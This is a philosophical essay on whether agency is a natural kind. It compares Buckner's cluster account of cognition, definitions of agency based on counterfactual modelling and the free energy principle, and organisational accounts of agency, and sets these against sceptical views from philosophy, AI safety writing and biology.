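The most detailed attempt to treat a psychological category as a cluster kind is Buckner's account of cognition. He wanted to settle disputes over whether an animal's behaviour is "cognitive" or "mere association" (learning that one thing goes with another, as Pavlov's dogs did). He started with the tests psychologists already use to decide such cases, rather than with a definition, and found that they test for eight forms of flexibility.

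| Form of flexibility | What it is | An example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Context-sensitivity | Reacting differently to the same cue in different settings | On hearing the alarm call for an eagle, vervet monkeys in a treetop run out of the tree, while those in bushes take deeper cover |
| Speed | Solving unfamiliar problems quickly | Harry Harlow's monkeys improved faster on each new problem of the same type |
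| Class formation | Sorting by a firm boundary, and not by how similar things look | After seeing many triangles, pigeons stop responding abruptly when a shape is not one |
| Higher-order and abstract learning | Learning relations between things | Sarah, a chimpanzee, worked out that banana is to banana peel as orange is to orange peel |
| Multi-modality | Combining the senses | Horses look longer if a familiar horse walks out of sight and another horse's call comes from that direction |
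| Inhibition | Dropping a learned response when circumstances change | Experimenters swap the rewarded and unrewarded choices and see whether the animal switches |
| Monotonic integration | Putting things in order along a scale | Animals that have learned to pick A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E then pick B over D |
| Expectation generation and monitoring | Noticing when something breaks a regularity | Rooks look longer at pictures of a container floating in mid-air |

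A process can be cognitive without having all eight forms, but one or two are not enough. Buckner's example is taste aversion. An animal that falls ill after eating something may avoid that taste from then on, so the learning is very fast. But it lacks the other forms, since the animal links tastes with nausea and little else, and cannot quickly suppress the response.

A list of tests that psychologists happen to use might only reflect the history of psychology. Buckner grants that a sceptic could reasonably see cognition as a dozen unrelated abilities with one name. To answer the sceptic, he has to show that the eight forms tend to occur together and that at least one shared causal mechanism explains why. He cites studies of birds and mammals for the first claim. For the second, he proposes two possible mechanisms: a group of brain structures around the hippocampus that seem to specialise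 in recording how things relate to one another, and a pattern of connections that many networks across the brain could share. He suspects that the two may be connected, because the structures around the hippocampus may help to set up the wider networks.

In this theory, findings about the mechanism can change the list of properties. If scientists found that an unrelated mechanism produced multi-modality, for example, they should drop multi-modality from the cluster. Buckner, borrowing a phrase of Boyd's, calls this a "modest embarrassment". The shorter list would give them a better idea of what the mechanism is, which might lead to further changes. Cognition is whatever this process would end with. Dropping a property therefore doesn't refute Buckner's theory, as losing the defining property would refute an essentialist's.

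Buckner compares cognition to metal. Gold, iron and lithium are different kinds, but they share a way of holding their outer electrons that explains why metals tend to be shiny, solid and good at conducting electricity. The same theory explains why mercury, an odd metal, is liquid at room temperature. He thinks octopuses and insects may be odd cases of cognition in the same way, depending on how similar their brain structures turn out to be to ours.

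Some researchers built a model that explains, with associations and no rules, how rats come to choose B over D, and offered it as a simpler alternative to the cognitive explanation. Buckner replies that the model succeeds only because its structure, which they based on the hippocampus, records combinations of cues. He argues that an animal with that structure ought to pass many of the other tests too, so the model describes one way of being cognitive. For him, calling a process "merely" association is a prediction that it will fail the other tests.

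### A candidate list for agency

Nobody seems to have published a list of the properties of an agency cluster comparable to Buckner's list for cognition. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) comes close, but it treats general intelligence rather than agency as a cluster kind, with mechanisms such as neural development and executive control keeping reasoning, memory and perception together in one person. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives four properties of agentic computer systems: persisting over time, acting without prompting, pursuing objectives and operating in open environments. None of these is new, since some programs already ran in the background for months and old planning programs pursued objectives. The paper counts as new the combination of all four in one general-purpose system, which foundation models (large models trained on very broad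 data) have made possible. This is close to a cluster with a cause, but it covers only software.

Most of the other published definitions require one or a few properties. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) follows the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues in requiring an agent to act, perceive and have goals. This deliberately weak definition counts all living things, including bacteria, as agents, as well as robots and, more controversially, companies and nation states. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, connect agency with goal-directedness and with the control that the parts of an organised whole have over one another, which lets an organism act independently of its surroundings. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) requires an agent to model the world, compare the consequences of different actions and choose the one that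 best serves its goals. It notes that other definitions equate agency with self-maintenance. Potter's doctoral thesis on how agency fits into natural science adds control by the agent as a whole and the ability to do otherwise.

If agency is a cluster kind, definitions like these might each describe a different part of it. The list below takes its properties from them and adds learning, because so many of Buckner's tests involve it. Like the list Buckner expected to revise, it is a starting point, and none of these writers has endorsed it as a cluster.

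| Property | What to look for | Something that has it and few of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reaches an end state despite disturbances and from different starting points | A thermostat |
| Self-maintenance | Keeps itself in existence by its own activity | A candle flame |
| Sensing and acting | Detects its surroundings and responds to them | An automatic door |
| Learning | Changes what it does because of what has happened to it | A spam filter |
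| Internal models | Represents its surroundings well enough to predict them | A weather forecasting program |
| Planning | Compares courses of action before taking one | A satnav |
| Unity of purpose | Its parts serve the same ends | A wristwatch |

The right-hand column gives a reason not to treat any one property as sufficient for agency. No property seems to be necessary either. Bacteria do not compare courses of action. A smoker who hides her own cigarettes lacks unity of purpose. Henry Molaison, the patient known as H.M., could hardly acquire new cognitive skills after surgeons removed part of his brain, but he enjoyed crosswords and chatting to the people who studied him. A definition that required all seven properties would exclude him, though nobody thinks he stopped being an agent.

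The seven items are not independent. A satnav is a poor example of planning alone, because it cannot compare routes without a map, which is an internal model. Almost anything that reaches an end state despite disturbances must also detect the disturbances and respond to them. Something that plans and holds a goal will therefore score on four items, though it has perhaps two separate abilities. Joffe and colleagues made the same complaint about the list for life.

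The list also needs a mechanism. The most natural proposal is that the properties favour one another, as Boyd allowed. A living thing falls apart unless it takes in food, so it has something to pursue. An animal that has to find its food does better if it can sense where the food is, and better still if it remembers where the food was. Once it can remember, it can start to anticipate. At each step, the earlier properties make the next one useful, so natural selection favours it. Whether the properties do occur together in organisms in this way is an empirical question.

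This account starts with self-maintenance, but self-maintenance might not belong on the list. Suppose biologists found that one mechanism, such as a certain type of nervous system, accounts for learning, models and planning, while metabolism has little to do with them. On Buckner's procedure, self-maintenance should then drop out of the cluster, however typical of agents it is. Alternatively, planning might depend so much on having a body to maintain that the rest of the list makes little sense without self-maintenance. Either finding would matter more to whether a machine that plans and learns but does not maintain itself counts as an agent than any single test of its abilities.

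### Thermostats

A thermostat holds a room at 20 °C even when somebody opens a window. If agency were only goal-directedness, the thermostat would be an agent, and it does qualify as one under some definitions in artificial intelligence. Cluster theorists can say that it has one property of agents without the rest of the cluster, as taste aversion has one property of cognition without the others. This is an attractive feature of the view, but it is less straightforward than it sounds.

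A thermostat has three of the properties on the list: it is goal-directed, it senses and acts, and its few parts all serve the same end. The bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar, has those three and self-maintenance. (Whether it learns is disputed.) If membership depended only on the number of properties, a difference of one would separate the thermostat, which hardly anyone regards as an agent, from *E. coli*, which many biologists regard as one.

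The thermostat's three properties, however, come from one simple loop. A typical old-fashioned model contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and completes a circuit, which turns on the heating. Anyone who understands how the strip works knows that the thermostat senses, acts and has a goal, so it is about right to count these as one property.

We can distinguish a bacterium from a thermostat better by what one property lets us predict than by counting the properties each has. If you learn that a bacterium swims towards sugar, you can expect it to take in the sugar, repair its membrane, avoid some poisons and divide. Learning that a thermostat holds a room at 20 °C gives you no reason to expect any other property on the list. The thermostat is therefore not a borderline agent, just as a hoverfly with a wasp's bands is not a borderline wasp.

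This answer works for the thermostat with the metal strip, but modern thermostats are a harder case. Some learn when a household gets up, estimate how quickly the house warms, and work out when to start heating so that the kitchen is warm at seven. Such a thermostat is goal-directed, senses and acts, learns, uses a model, plans in a limited sense, and has unity of purpose. It lacks only self-maintenance among the seven properties, so it has more of them than the bacterium does.

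A cluster theorist has two ways to respond. She can follow Buckner on taste aversion and say that the abilities are too narrow. The device can learn only about times and temperatures, so finding that it learns gives little reason to expect other kinds of learning. This seems right, but narrowness comes in degrees, and each new model may be a little less narrow than the last. Or she can say that nothing ties the properties together except that engineers put them in one at a time. That is less convincing, because learning improves a device's predictions, which gives engineers who build a predicting device a good reason to make it learn as well. The properties occur together in their products for much the same reason as they might in animals. If a habit of good design can be a sustaining mechanism, the learning thermostat is a borderline case of agency. Boyd expects such cases and would not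 be troubled by this one, but calling the thermostat borderline is a weaker claim than saying the view excludes it.

Other views besides the cluster view can also exclude the thermostat. Deery's distinction between Romeo and the filings would exclude it, because a thermostat has only one means to its end. If the boiler breaks, the strip keeps completing its circuit while the room gets colder, whereas a cold person would light a fire, put on a jumper or go next door. Someone who thinks that agency is a single property could say that this property is strong equifinality, which the thermostat lacks.

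## The case that agency has one defining property

Romeo can reach Juliet by many routes because he can think about routes he has not taken. When he comes to the wall, he can foresee that climbing it will put him in her garden and standing beside it will not. Some philosophers think an ability like this is what makes something an agent. Others look to the way living things maintain themselves. Both groups disagree with the cluster theorist because they hold that nothing can be an agent without the property they pick out.

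### Modelling what one's actions would lead to

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, holds that the essential property of agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. A counterfactual model represents what would happen if something were true, whether or not it ever is. A driver who thinks the motorway would take an hour and the coast road two has a model of both journeys, although she will make only one.

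Davoody Beni calls this property super-explanatory, meaning that it explains why a kind's other properties occur together, as the number of protons does for gold. For agency, the explanation might go as follows. A system that predicts the outcomes of its actions needs information about its surroundings, so it has a use for senses. Some of its predictions will be wrong, so it does better if it learns. To choose between outcomes it has to rank them, which gives it something like a goal. If an obstacle blocks one route to that goal, it may be able to use its model to find another. Self-maintenance does not follow in the same way, because a system could predict the results of its actions very well and do nothing to keep itself in existence.

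On this view, agency is a functional kind, defined by what its members can do rather than by what they are made of, as gold is. Clocks are another example, since a sundial and a quartz watch have no parts in common but both tell the time. If agency is like this, a machine that can model the outcomes of its actions is an agent in the full sense. Davoody Beni describes his definition as deliberately flexible and inclusive, and intends it to cover both natural and artificial agents.

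### The free energy principle

The idea grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which starts from the fact that living things stay within a narrow range of states. A desert lizard, for example, keeps its body temperature much steadier than the sand's. The theory treats such a creature as if it had a statistical model that predicts what it will sense, and as if it adjusted itself and its surroundings to keep its sensations unsurprising. In this technical sense, an observation is more surprising the less probable it is according to the model.

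Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, write the free energy of a system as

F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)]

where *o* is what the system observes, *m* is its model, *s* is the hidden state of the world behind the observation, and *Q* is the system's current guess about that state. The surprise is −log P(o | m). The KL term measures how far the guess is from the best one that the model allows, given the observation. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

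Suppose a lizard's model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the lizard being too hot. A sensor in its skin fires with probability 0.8 when the lizard is too hot and 0.2 when it is not, and the sensor has just fired. The model gave this a probability of 0.32, so the surprise is 1.14, using natural logarithms. If the lizard keeps its guess of 0.2, its free energy is 1.33. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is too hot is now 0.5, and adopting that guess lowers the free energy to 1.14. No other guess would lower it further, but the lizard can also crawl into the shade. If the sensor then goes quiet, which had a probability of 0.68, the free energy falls to 0.39 once the lizard updates its guess again. The lizard can therefore reduce free energy both by perceiving and by acting. The model represents its goal of staying cool as an expectation that it usually is cool.

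The free energy principle applies to far too much to define agency. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes it as so simple that it is almost tautological. The review compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which is a general description of things and not a falsifiable theory about how they behave. Beni and Friston agree that the free energy principle can describe a cup of tea cooling to room temperature, and even evolution by natural selection, but they do not think either has the sort of agency people have.

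They separate people from teacups by looking at whether a system also minimises *expected* free energy, which depends on what it would observe if it took one action or another. The cup does not, since how fast it cools depends only on how much warmer it is than the room now. But a woman about to drink the tea can consider several actions. The expected free energy of each is its expected cost minus the information she expects to gain from it.

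Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the tea is hot enough to burn her. If it is, a gulp brings a loss of 10 and a sip a loss of 1. There are no other losses, so the expected loss is 5 for gulping and 0.5 for sipping. Either would tell her whether the tea is too hot, which is worth 0.69 on the same logarithmic scale as before. Subtracting the value of the information from the expected loss gives an expected free energy of 4.31 for gulping, −0.19 for sipping and 0 for leaving the cup alone. She therefore sips, and adds milk if the tea is too hot. Sipping is better than doing nothing only because of what she will learn. To make this choice she has to represent three courses of action, two of which never happen. Natural selection does nothing equivalent, because it acts only on organisms that exist.

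Describing a system in these terms does not show that it contains such a model. Beni and Friston write that sophisticated systems "look as if they" evaluate the consequences of different choices, and they warn against reading this sort of model as a literal picture of what it describes. Their caution suits their aim of offering a measure of different kinds of goal-directedness rather than a set of fixed categories. But an essence has to be something agents really have. Anyone who bases a definition on this work must add that agents actually make these models, and say how an investigator could tell.

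The definition does not depend on the free energy principle, though. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* reaches much the same conception from everyday deliberation and supports it with philosophers' work on moral responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for instance, require a responsible agent to recognise reasons and respond to them, and Robert Kane emphasises the weighing of alternatives. This agreement is probably better evidence for the definition than the mathematics is, but it is little evidence about bacteria, because these philosophers were trying to explain human responsibility.

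### Agents that keep themselves going

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set out an organisational account of agency in *Defining Agency*. They object that most definitions of an agent use words that are as hard to explain as "agent" itself. A well-known artificial intelligence textbook, for example, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, but doesn't explain what counts as acting. They start instead from a description they hope is uncontroversial. An agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment. From this they derive three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

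Barandiaran and colleagues' model case is a bacterium swimming towards food. *E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When its motors turn one way, the cell runs roughly straight ahead, and when they turn the other way, it tumbles and ends up pointing in a random direction. It cannot steer towards sugar, but as it runs, it compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and if the concentration is rising, it tends to tumble later. Its runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than its runs away from it, and on average it moves up the gradient. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the cell has no notion of its own movement through space and senses only an intensity that rises and falls.

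*Individuality* means that the system itself, and not an observer, determines where it ends and its environment begins. A pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because we find it useful to group them. *E. coli* is a unit however we group things, because its reactions produce its membrane and the membrane holds the reactions together. Barandiaran and colleagues define such a system as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated from the rest. The cell's reactions depend on the sugar outside, but the sugar does not depend on the cell, so it is part of the environment. They argue that if an agent were an individual only because an observer treated it as one, we would have to explain what made the observer an individual, and so on without end.

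*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of activity. One might think that an agent is whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. One might look instead for statistical signs of which side is influencing the other, but apart from a split second at the start, a man diving off a cliff moves much like a man who fell. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask only that the system change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They write this as

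dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

In the first two lines, the system *S* and the environment *E* have the same role, since each changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions *Q*. The last line adds an asymmetry, because for some period *T* the state of the system changes *p*, one of those conditions, and the environment does not normally do so. The diver changes *p* when he pushes off from the edge. *E. coli* does so when it reverses its motors, because this alters how it will meet the sugar. A cell that takes in water by osmosis does not change any such condition, so osmosis is not an action, even when it benefits the cell.

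*Normativity* means that the system regulates its activity by norms of its own. A Parkinson's tremor starts in the patient's body, but we do not call it an action, because it does not serve anything she needs or is trying to do. Norms make failure possible. A bacterium can fail to find food, and the failure matters to it because it will die without food, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A robot may also fail, but only by its designer's standards. An agent has to be the source of its activity as well as of the norm. When a cat warms her kitten, this satisfies a norm that comes from the kitten's body, but the cat is the agent because she does the warming.

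These conditions resemble a short list that a cluster theorist might draw up, except that all of them are required. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that they have a common source in one type of organisation. A system that must continually rebuild itself is thereby an individual with something to lose, and it will eventually have to act to avoid losing it. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that regulates its exchanges with its environment in ways that help to maintain it. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed a related view in a 2015 book, and Fulda summarises its central idea, "closure of constraints", in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*. A constraint is a part that channels a process, as an enzyme channels a reaction. Constraints are closed if they produce and maintain one another, as the enzymes and membrane of a bacterium do. On this view, closure makes the system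 what it is, and agency is its capacity to interact with its surroundings in ways that maintain the closure.

The textbook example of *E. coli* swimming towards sugar is weaker evidence of agency than it seems. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler showed that mutants unable to use a sugar as food still swam towards it, because the sensors for such sugars respond to the molecule itself, whether or not it benefits the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues specify that their bacterium's swimming depends on its metabolism. They add in a footnote that a subsystem with a fixed norm, which takes no account of the state of the whole, acts as an external constraint on the agent. The sugar sensors seem rather like such a subsystem. *E. coli* probably still qualifies as an agent, because it also has receptors that respond to its internal energy level.

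Harmful actions such as smoking raise a different difficulty. Segundo-Ortin (2020), in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, mentions smoking as an objection to a theory that explains intentions by natural selection, and it seems to count equally against the idea that an agent's norms come from keeping itself alive. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that the self-sustaining processes need not be metabolic. They allow networks of brain activity or of habits, and a habit that persists through repetition can set a norm, which a smoker violates by going a day without cigarettes. But the more kinds of self-sustaining process can set norms, the less the definition excludes. This answer also makes being alive sufficient for agency but not necessary. A machine could qualify if its processes sustained one another, though a language model seems not to, because its stored parameters last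 whether or not it does anything.

Segundo-Ortin mainly objects that accounts in this tradition don't explain how organisms gain access to the features of their surroundings that matter for action. This gap in the explanation does not show that the definition is wrong.

### Three cases that divide the definitions

The two definitions agree about a woman choosing what to have for dinner, but they come apart quickly once we leave people like her.

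| Case | Davoody Beni's definition | The organisational account |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a sugar gradient | Apparently not an agent, because it does not compare possible actions | An agent |
| A chess program | Apparently an agent, because it compares the results of possible moves | Not an agent, because it does not maintain itself |
| A person in dreamless sleep | An agent through an ability she is not using | An agent that is still regulating her breathing and temperature |

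*E. coli* compares the present with the recent past, but it does not compare the possible outcomes of running and tumbling. Beni and Friston say that a single cell may lack advanced agency, though they do not deny that it has a simpler sort of goal-directedness. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) also ties agency to modelling, but it counts even a simple classification of information from the environment as building a model. A bacterium that sorts moments into "rising" and "falling" might meet that standard, but it would still lack the model of its own actions' outcomes that Davoody Beni requires.

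Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine around 200 million positions a second by working out what would follow from each possible move and reply. It is hard to think of a more literal counterfactual model of the outcomes of one's actions. But Deep Blue did nothing to keep itself running, and losing would not have damaged it. The norm that it should win came from IBM and the rules of chess.

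Both accounts count the sleeper as an agent. Davoody Beni's definition refers to an ability, and the sleeper still has the ability to plan. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to change how it interacts with its environment only "at certain times, but not necessarily always". They also define agency relative to a particular interaction, so the sleeper can be an agent with respect to her breathing but not with respect to a conversation in the next room. The accounts disagree about someone who has permanently lost consciousness but still breathes, digests food and heals. She has lost the ability to model outcomes but kept much of the organisation, so she would remain an agent on the organisational account but not on Davoody Beni's.

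The choice of definition also affects whether machines could count as agents. Enactive theorists such as Barandiaran generally hold that mind is continuous with life. Kara (2025), in *Agency in artificial systems*, argues that this idea prevents further discussion of genuine agency in non-living systems, and turns to the free energy principle for a view that permits it. This criticism is too strong when applied to Barandiaran and colleagues, who explicitly leave room for agents that do not metabolise. But on their definition, such an agent would still need some other kind of self-sustaining organisation, however well it could plan.

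### Is the defining property only a mechanism?

A cluster theorist can accept most of what these writers say about explanation. If agents sense, learn and pursue goals because they can model outcomes, then that ability is a sustaining mechanism, which Boyd's account already allows for. The same is true of self-maintaining organisation. The two sides still disagree about whether something that lacks the proposed defining property can be an agent.

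Gold's atomic number and its other properties always go together. The two properties proposed as defining agency, a model of alternative actions and closure of constraints, don't match the rest of the cluster so neatly. *E. coli* has much of the cluster without a model of alternative actions. Deep Blue had such a model, but that was no reason to expect it to look after itself or to pursue anything except winning at chess. Closure of constraints explains self-maintenance and unity of purpose well, but it does not explain why some organisms plan and others do not. Each property seems to explain part of the cluster.

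Fulda's way of combining the two roles suits the cluster theorist fairly well, although he is not defending clusters. He notes that an amoeba hunting paramecia and a cheetah hunting a gazelle show the same pattern of pursuit, even though one engulfs its prey and the other runs it down. He would identify agents by such patterns, then use closure of constraints to explain how organisms produce them. He thinks the mistake in the organisational account is what he calls scientific essentialism. If internal organisation could explain everything an agent does, there would be nothing left for its goals to explain. On his proposal, closure is still important because it makes agency physically possible, but we don't use it to identify agency.

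Those who want a definition can reasonably object that a cluster with no required property cannot settle disputes. If one biologist says that *E. coli* is an agent and another denies it, the cluster theorist can tell them that it has some of the properties and lacks others, but both already knew that. The same problem arises with Deep Blue. Boyd accepted that some cases have no correct answer, but a theory that can always call a hard case borderline is difficult to refute. Barandiaran and colleagues make the related complaint that loose definitions do not allow a progressive scientific programme. They commit to a strict definition and accept that later evidence may force them to revise it.

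The cluster theorist can reply that a definition settles disputes only among people who accept it. Both Davoody Beni and Barandiaran and colleagues name a property that agency requires, yet they still seem to disagree about whether *E. coli* is an agent. Their answers are also not always as definite as they look, since someone has to decide how simple a model can be or whether a fixed response to sugar counts as the cell's own norm. But it is fair to ask the cluster theorist for a decision, and she can give one only by saying which mechanism makes the properties occur together. Until she does, her view is compatible with almost any verdict on a bacterium or a chess program.

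Evidence could favour one of the definitions. Davoody Beni claims that the ability to model the outcomes of one's actions is super-explanatory. This claim would look much stronger if systems that gained the ability regularly had the other properties of agents too, even when nobody had built those properties in. If the other properties were just as common in systems without the ability, it would be hard to see why an agent must have it.

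## The case that agency is not a natural kind

Cluster theorists and those who define agency by a single property both expect the properties of agents to occur together, but disagree about why. Others think there is nothing to explain. Some philosophers of action compare the word "agent" to "game". Some writers on AI safety treat agency as a way of making sense of complicated things, some philosophers of biology think it explains nothing about organisms, and some social scientists think it lies in how people treat one another. These claims are separate, so evidence against one may not affect the others.

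### Agents and games

In ethics, philosophers called constitutivists try to work out how we should live from what an agent is. David Velleman, for example, argues that agents necessarily aim to understand themselves. If he is right, nobody who acts can sensibly ask why she should have that aim. Elijah Millgram thinks arguments of this sort fail because there is nothing that all agents are like. On his "pluralism about action", the words "action" and "agent" work by family resemblance, as Wittgenstein thought "game" did. Millgram finds exceptions to every interesting thesis about what makes something an action, even the bland one that actions make progress towards an end point. (Someone humming in the bath is not getting anywhere.)

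Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, doubts that exceptions to the proposed definitions of agency prove that it is not a natural kind, because philosophers may not have found the right definition yet. Millgram could reply that they have failed every time so far and will probably fail again. Walden objects that we can't generalise in this way about agents if they are as varied as Millgram thinks. Games are different because people invented them, so we can be fairly confident that they have no hidden nature.

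This objection is a little hasty, since it draws a conclusion about agents from the failure of philosophers' definitions. Even if every future definition fails too, that shows only that agency has no defining property. Definitions of "horse" also have exceptions. "Agent" would be more like "game" than "horse" if knowing some of an agent's properties did not help us predict the others, and we cannot learn whether it does from a list of exceptions.

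Millgram's better argument is an analogy between theories of action and styles of programming. Dividing a program into self-contained functions was an invention, and a computer scientist who insisted that all programs must be written that way would have misunderstood what a program is. Millgram thinks philosophers make the same mistake when they argue about the true structure of action, because people design ways of controlling their own activity and can design new ones.

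Millgram supports this by comparing species. Weeds can live almost anywhere but fit nowhere very well, while specialists fit one place closely and die out if it changes. Humans can specialise closely and then do it again somewhere else, so he calls us "serial hyperspecializers", who can retrain from inking comics to firing a helicopter's guns. He contrasts us with an imaginary species that identifies its surroundings at birth, loads a suitable program and runs it until death.

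Walden points out that this gives human agency a nature after all, namely the capacity to reprogram oneself. He finds the same pattern in Immanuel Kant, for whom reason frees us from instinct, and in Jean-Paul Sartre, for whom no fact about a person settles who she is. By describing human agency as open, both say what it essentially involves. Walden doubts anyone could prove that agency must lack a nature without falling into this paradox.

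Walden himself proposes that agency has a nature, but one that people will never finish arguing about. He borrows the idea of an essentially contested concept from the philosopher W. B. Gallie and compares agency to art. Artists have to innovate, so each new work reopens the question of what art is, but an object that no possible audience could recognise as art is not art. Someone who invents a new way of living depends on other people in a similar way. A helicopter gunner needs a pilot, a professor needs students and colleagues who treat her as one, and even a religious hermit has to do things, such as praying, that would let an onlooker tell her from someone trying out the simple life. Walden distinguishes this kind of contest from vagueness, because the argument is not confined to borderline cases.

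Walden may well be right about people who choose how to live, but most candidates for agency make no such choice. Bacteria do not seek recognition, and he allows that a little zoology can tell us what a squirrel's agency involves. Even among people, the comics inker and the gunner both perceive, remember, plan and learn, and a psychologist who has studied one can predict a good deal about the other. These capacities can continue to occur together even if people never stop arguing about how to live.

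Millgram's comparison with programming is harder to dismiss, because it applies to machines too. If ways of controlling action are inventions, the next one may have little in common with the last. But variety in design does not rule out general truths. Alan Turing's work implies that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, and this holds in every general-purpose language.

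### Agency as a lens

In discussions of AI safety, people sometimes deny that agency is a natural kind because they expect a kind to have either a clear boundary or a single property that things have to different degrees, as with mass. Agency seems to have neither. A person's behaviour comes from a mixture of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb, and a chatbot's comes from its training and the character it is playing. On this view, "agent" is a simplification that helps us make sense of this complexity. Derek Parfit held a similar view of personal identity, on which once we know how someone's memories and character continue over time, there is no further fact about whether she is the same person.

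Critics reply that this standard may also rule out categories that biology accepts. If a natural kind is a category that our best science has good reason to use, as W. V. Quine's followers tend to think, agency may qualify as well as many other concepts in biology. The category of horses has no clear boundary, as Przewalski's horse shows, and no single property makes one animal more of a horse than another. Someone could accept this and add that "natural kind" is itself a category shaped by our interests, but then denying that agency is a natural kind would tell us little about agency in particular. The cluster account avoids the argument more directly, because Boyd never required a natural kind to have a clear boundary or a single scale.

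The more interesting part of the argument is its warning that people who think of agents as a fundamental type of thing tend to imagine a perfect agent and treat real agents as poor copies of it. They usually imagine it as maximising utility, a number that represents how much it wants each outcome.

The usual argument that an agent's preferences must fit a utility function is that she could otherwise lose money through a series of trades known as a money pump. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap one fruit for another she prefers. Starting with an apple, she pays for a cherry, then for a banana, then for an apple. She still has an apple but is three pence poorer.

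This follows only if she can compare every pair of options. Suppose she prefers being a good writer to being a mediocre one, but has no preference between either of these and being a lawyer. She could end up worse off by switching from good writer to lawyer and then to mediocre writer. But she can avoid this, without ranking writing against law, by refusing to give up her present career for anything that is not definitely better. This rule could be described as a utility function, but so could almost any behaviour, so that would show very little.

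The warning doesn't count against cluster kinds. Wilson and colleagues argued that variation among tigers is not a departure from a true form of the tiger, and someone who thinks agency is the same sort of kind has no reason to regard a woman with gaps in her preferences as a defective agent. The warning applies better to definitions that rest on one property, at least if the property comes in degrees, because people may then be tempted to regard whatever has the most of it as the truest agent.

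The word "agency" may also cover several categories. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, describes how the philosopher Samir Okasha places concepts of agency between two extremes. On the minimal concept, anything that acts from an internal rather than an external force is an agent. On the maximal concept, an agent's activity must express a prior intention. The concepts in between involve some kind of norm but demand less than the maximal one. If each concept picked out a different group with different causes, "agency" would resemble "jade", which turned out to name two minerals.

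### A concept without a research programme

In 2022 the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued that the idea of agency can fill gaps left by gene-centered explanations. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), they define agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to its conditions. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, find no evidence that this idea could advance experimental research. They think that feedback mechanisms at several scales, which evolved through natural selection, better explain the same phenomena.

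An experimenter can block a signalling molecule and see whether a cut finger still heals, but she can't remove the body's agency and leave everything else in place. Saying that the body is an agent whose goal is to heal doesn't help her predict when healing will fail, either. DiFrisco and Gawne also ask how anyone could tell what the goal is. If a stem cell dies without maturing, they see no way to decide whether its goal was to mature or to die. If a goal were simply any end state that a system reliably reaches, death would be a goal of animals, since they tend towards it from many starting points and despite many disturbances.

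DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that there are only two sorts of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other is the pursuit of a goal that a creature represents in its mind, as people and perhaps a few other animals do. They see nothing else common to yeast, ferns and mammals that biologists would need the word "agency" to describe.

Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, replies that they have made a category error, because agency is a phenomenon to be explained and not a rival explanation. Nobody gives up the concept of photosynthesis because chemists can describe how molecules absorb light and split water. Natural selection may explain why foxes chase hares, but not why this hare turned left, which depends on the ground, how tired it was and how close the fox had come. Hunger is also an adaptation, and physiologists still want to know how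 it works. Ball concedes that some proponents of agency have overreached and that it is hard to know which goals to attribute to a system.

His reply succeeds against anyone who thinks agency is unreal because it has mechanisms. But something can be real without belonging to a natural kind, like the spare tyre and the oranges in Buckner's car. Melting is a good scientific category because what physicists learn from one case carries over to others. For example, ice and iron each stay at a constant temperature while they melt. Ball gives no similar finding about agency. He suggests that we can ask the same questions about a fox pursuing a hare and a "phage" pursuing a bacterium, such as how each keeps its goal in view, but the answers may be quite different. (He probably means a phagocyte, a cell that hunts bacteria, since a phage is a virus that drifts until it meets one.) Quanta Magazine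 reports that biologists do not yet have a theory of agency that would support a research programme.

DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the idea that agency comes in degrees. Birds descend from wingless dinosaurs, but saying that those dinosaurs could fly a little explains nothing. This is a good objection to the idea that bacteria have a faint version of human deliberation, but a weaker one to the cluster view, on which an ancestor might have some of a kind's properties fully and others not at all. Some dinosaurs had feathers long before any could fly, and palaeontologists have learned about the origin of flight by finding out which features came first.

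The people involved have not come much closer to agreement. Okasha told Quanta Magazine that "agency" often seems no more than a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always studied. Sultan says that agency as she understands it involves no conscious desire, and that its presence in organisms is a testable hypothesis. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, focus more on whether explanations in terms of goals are useful. They find that such explanations can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but risk leaving things out.

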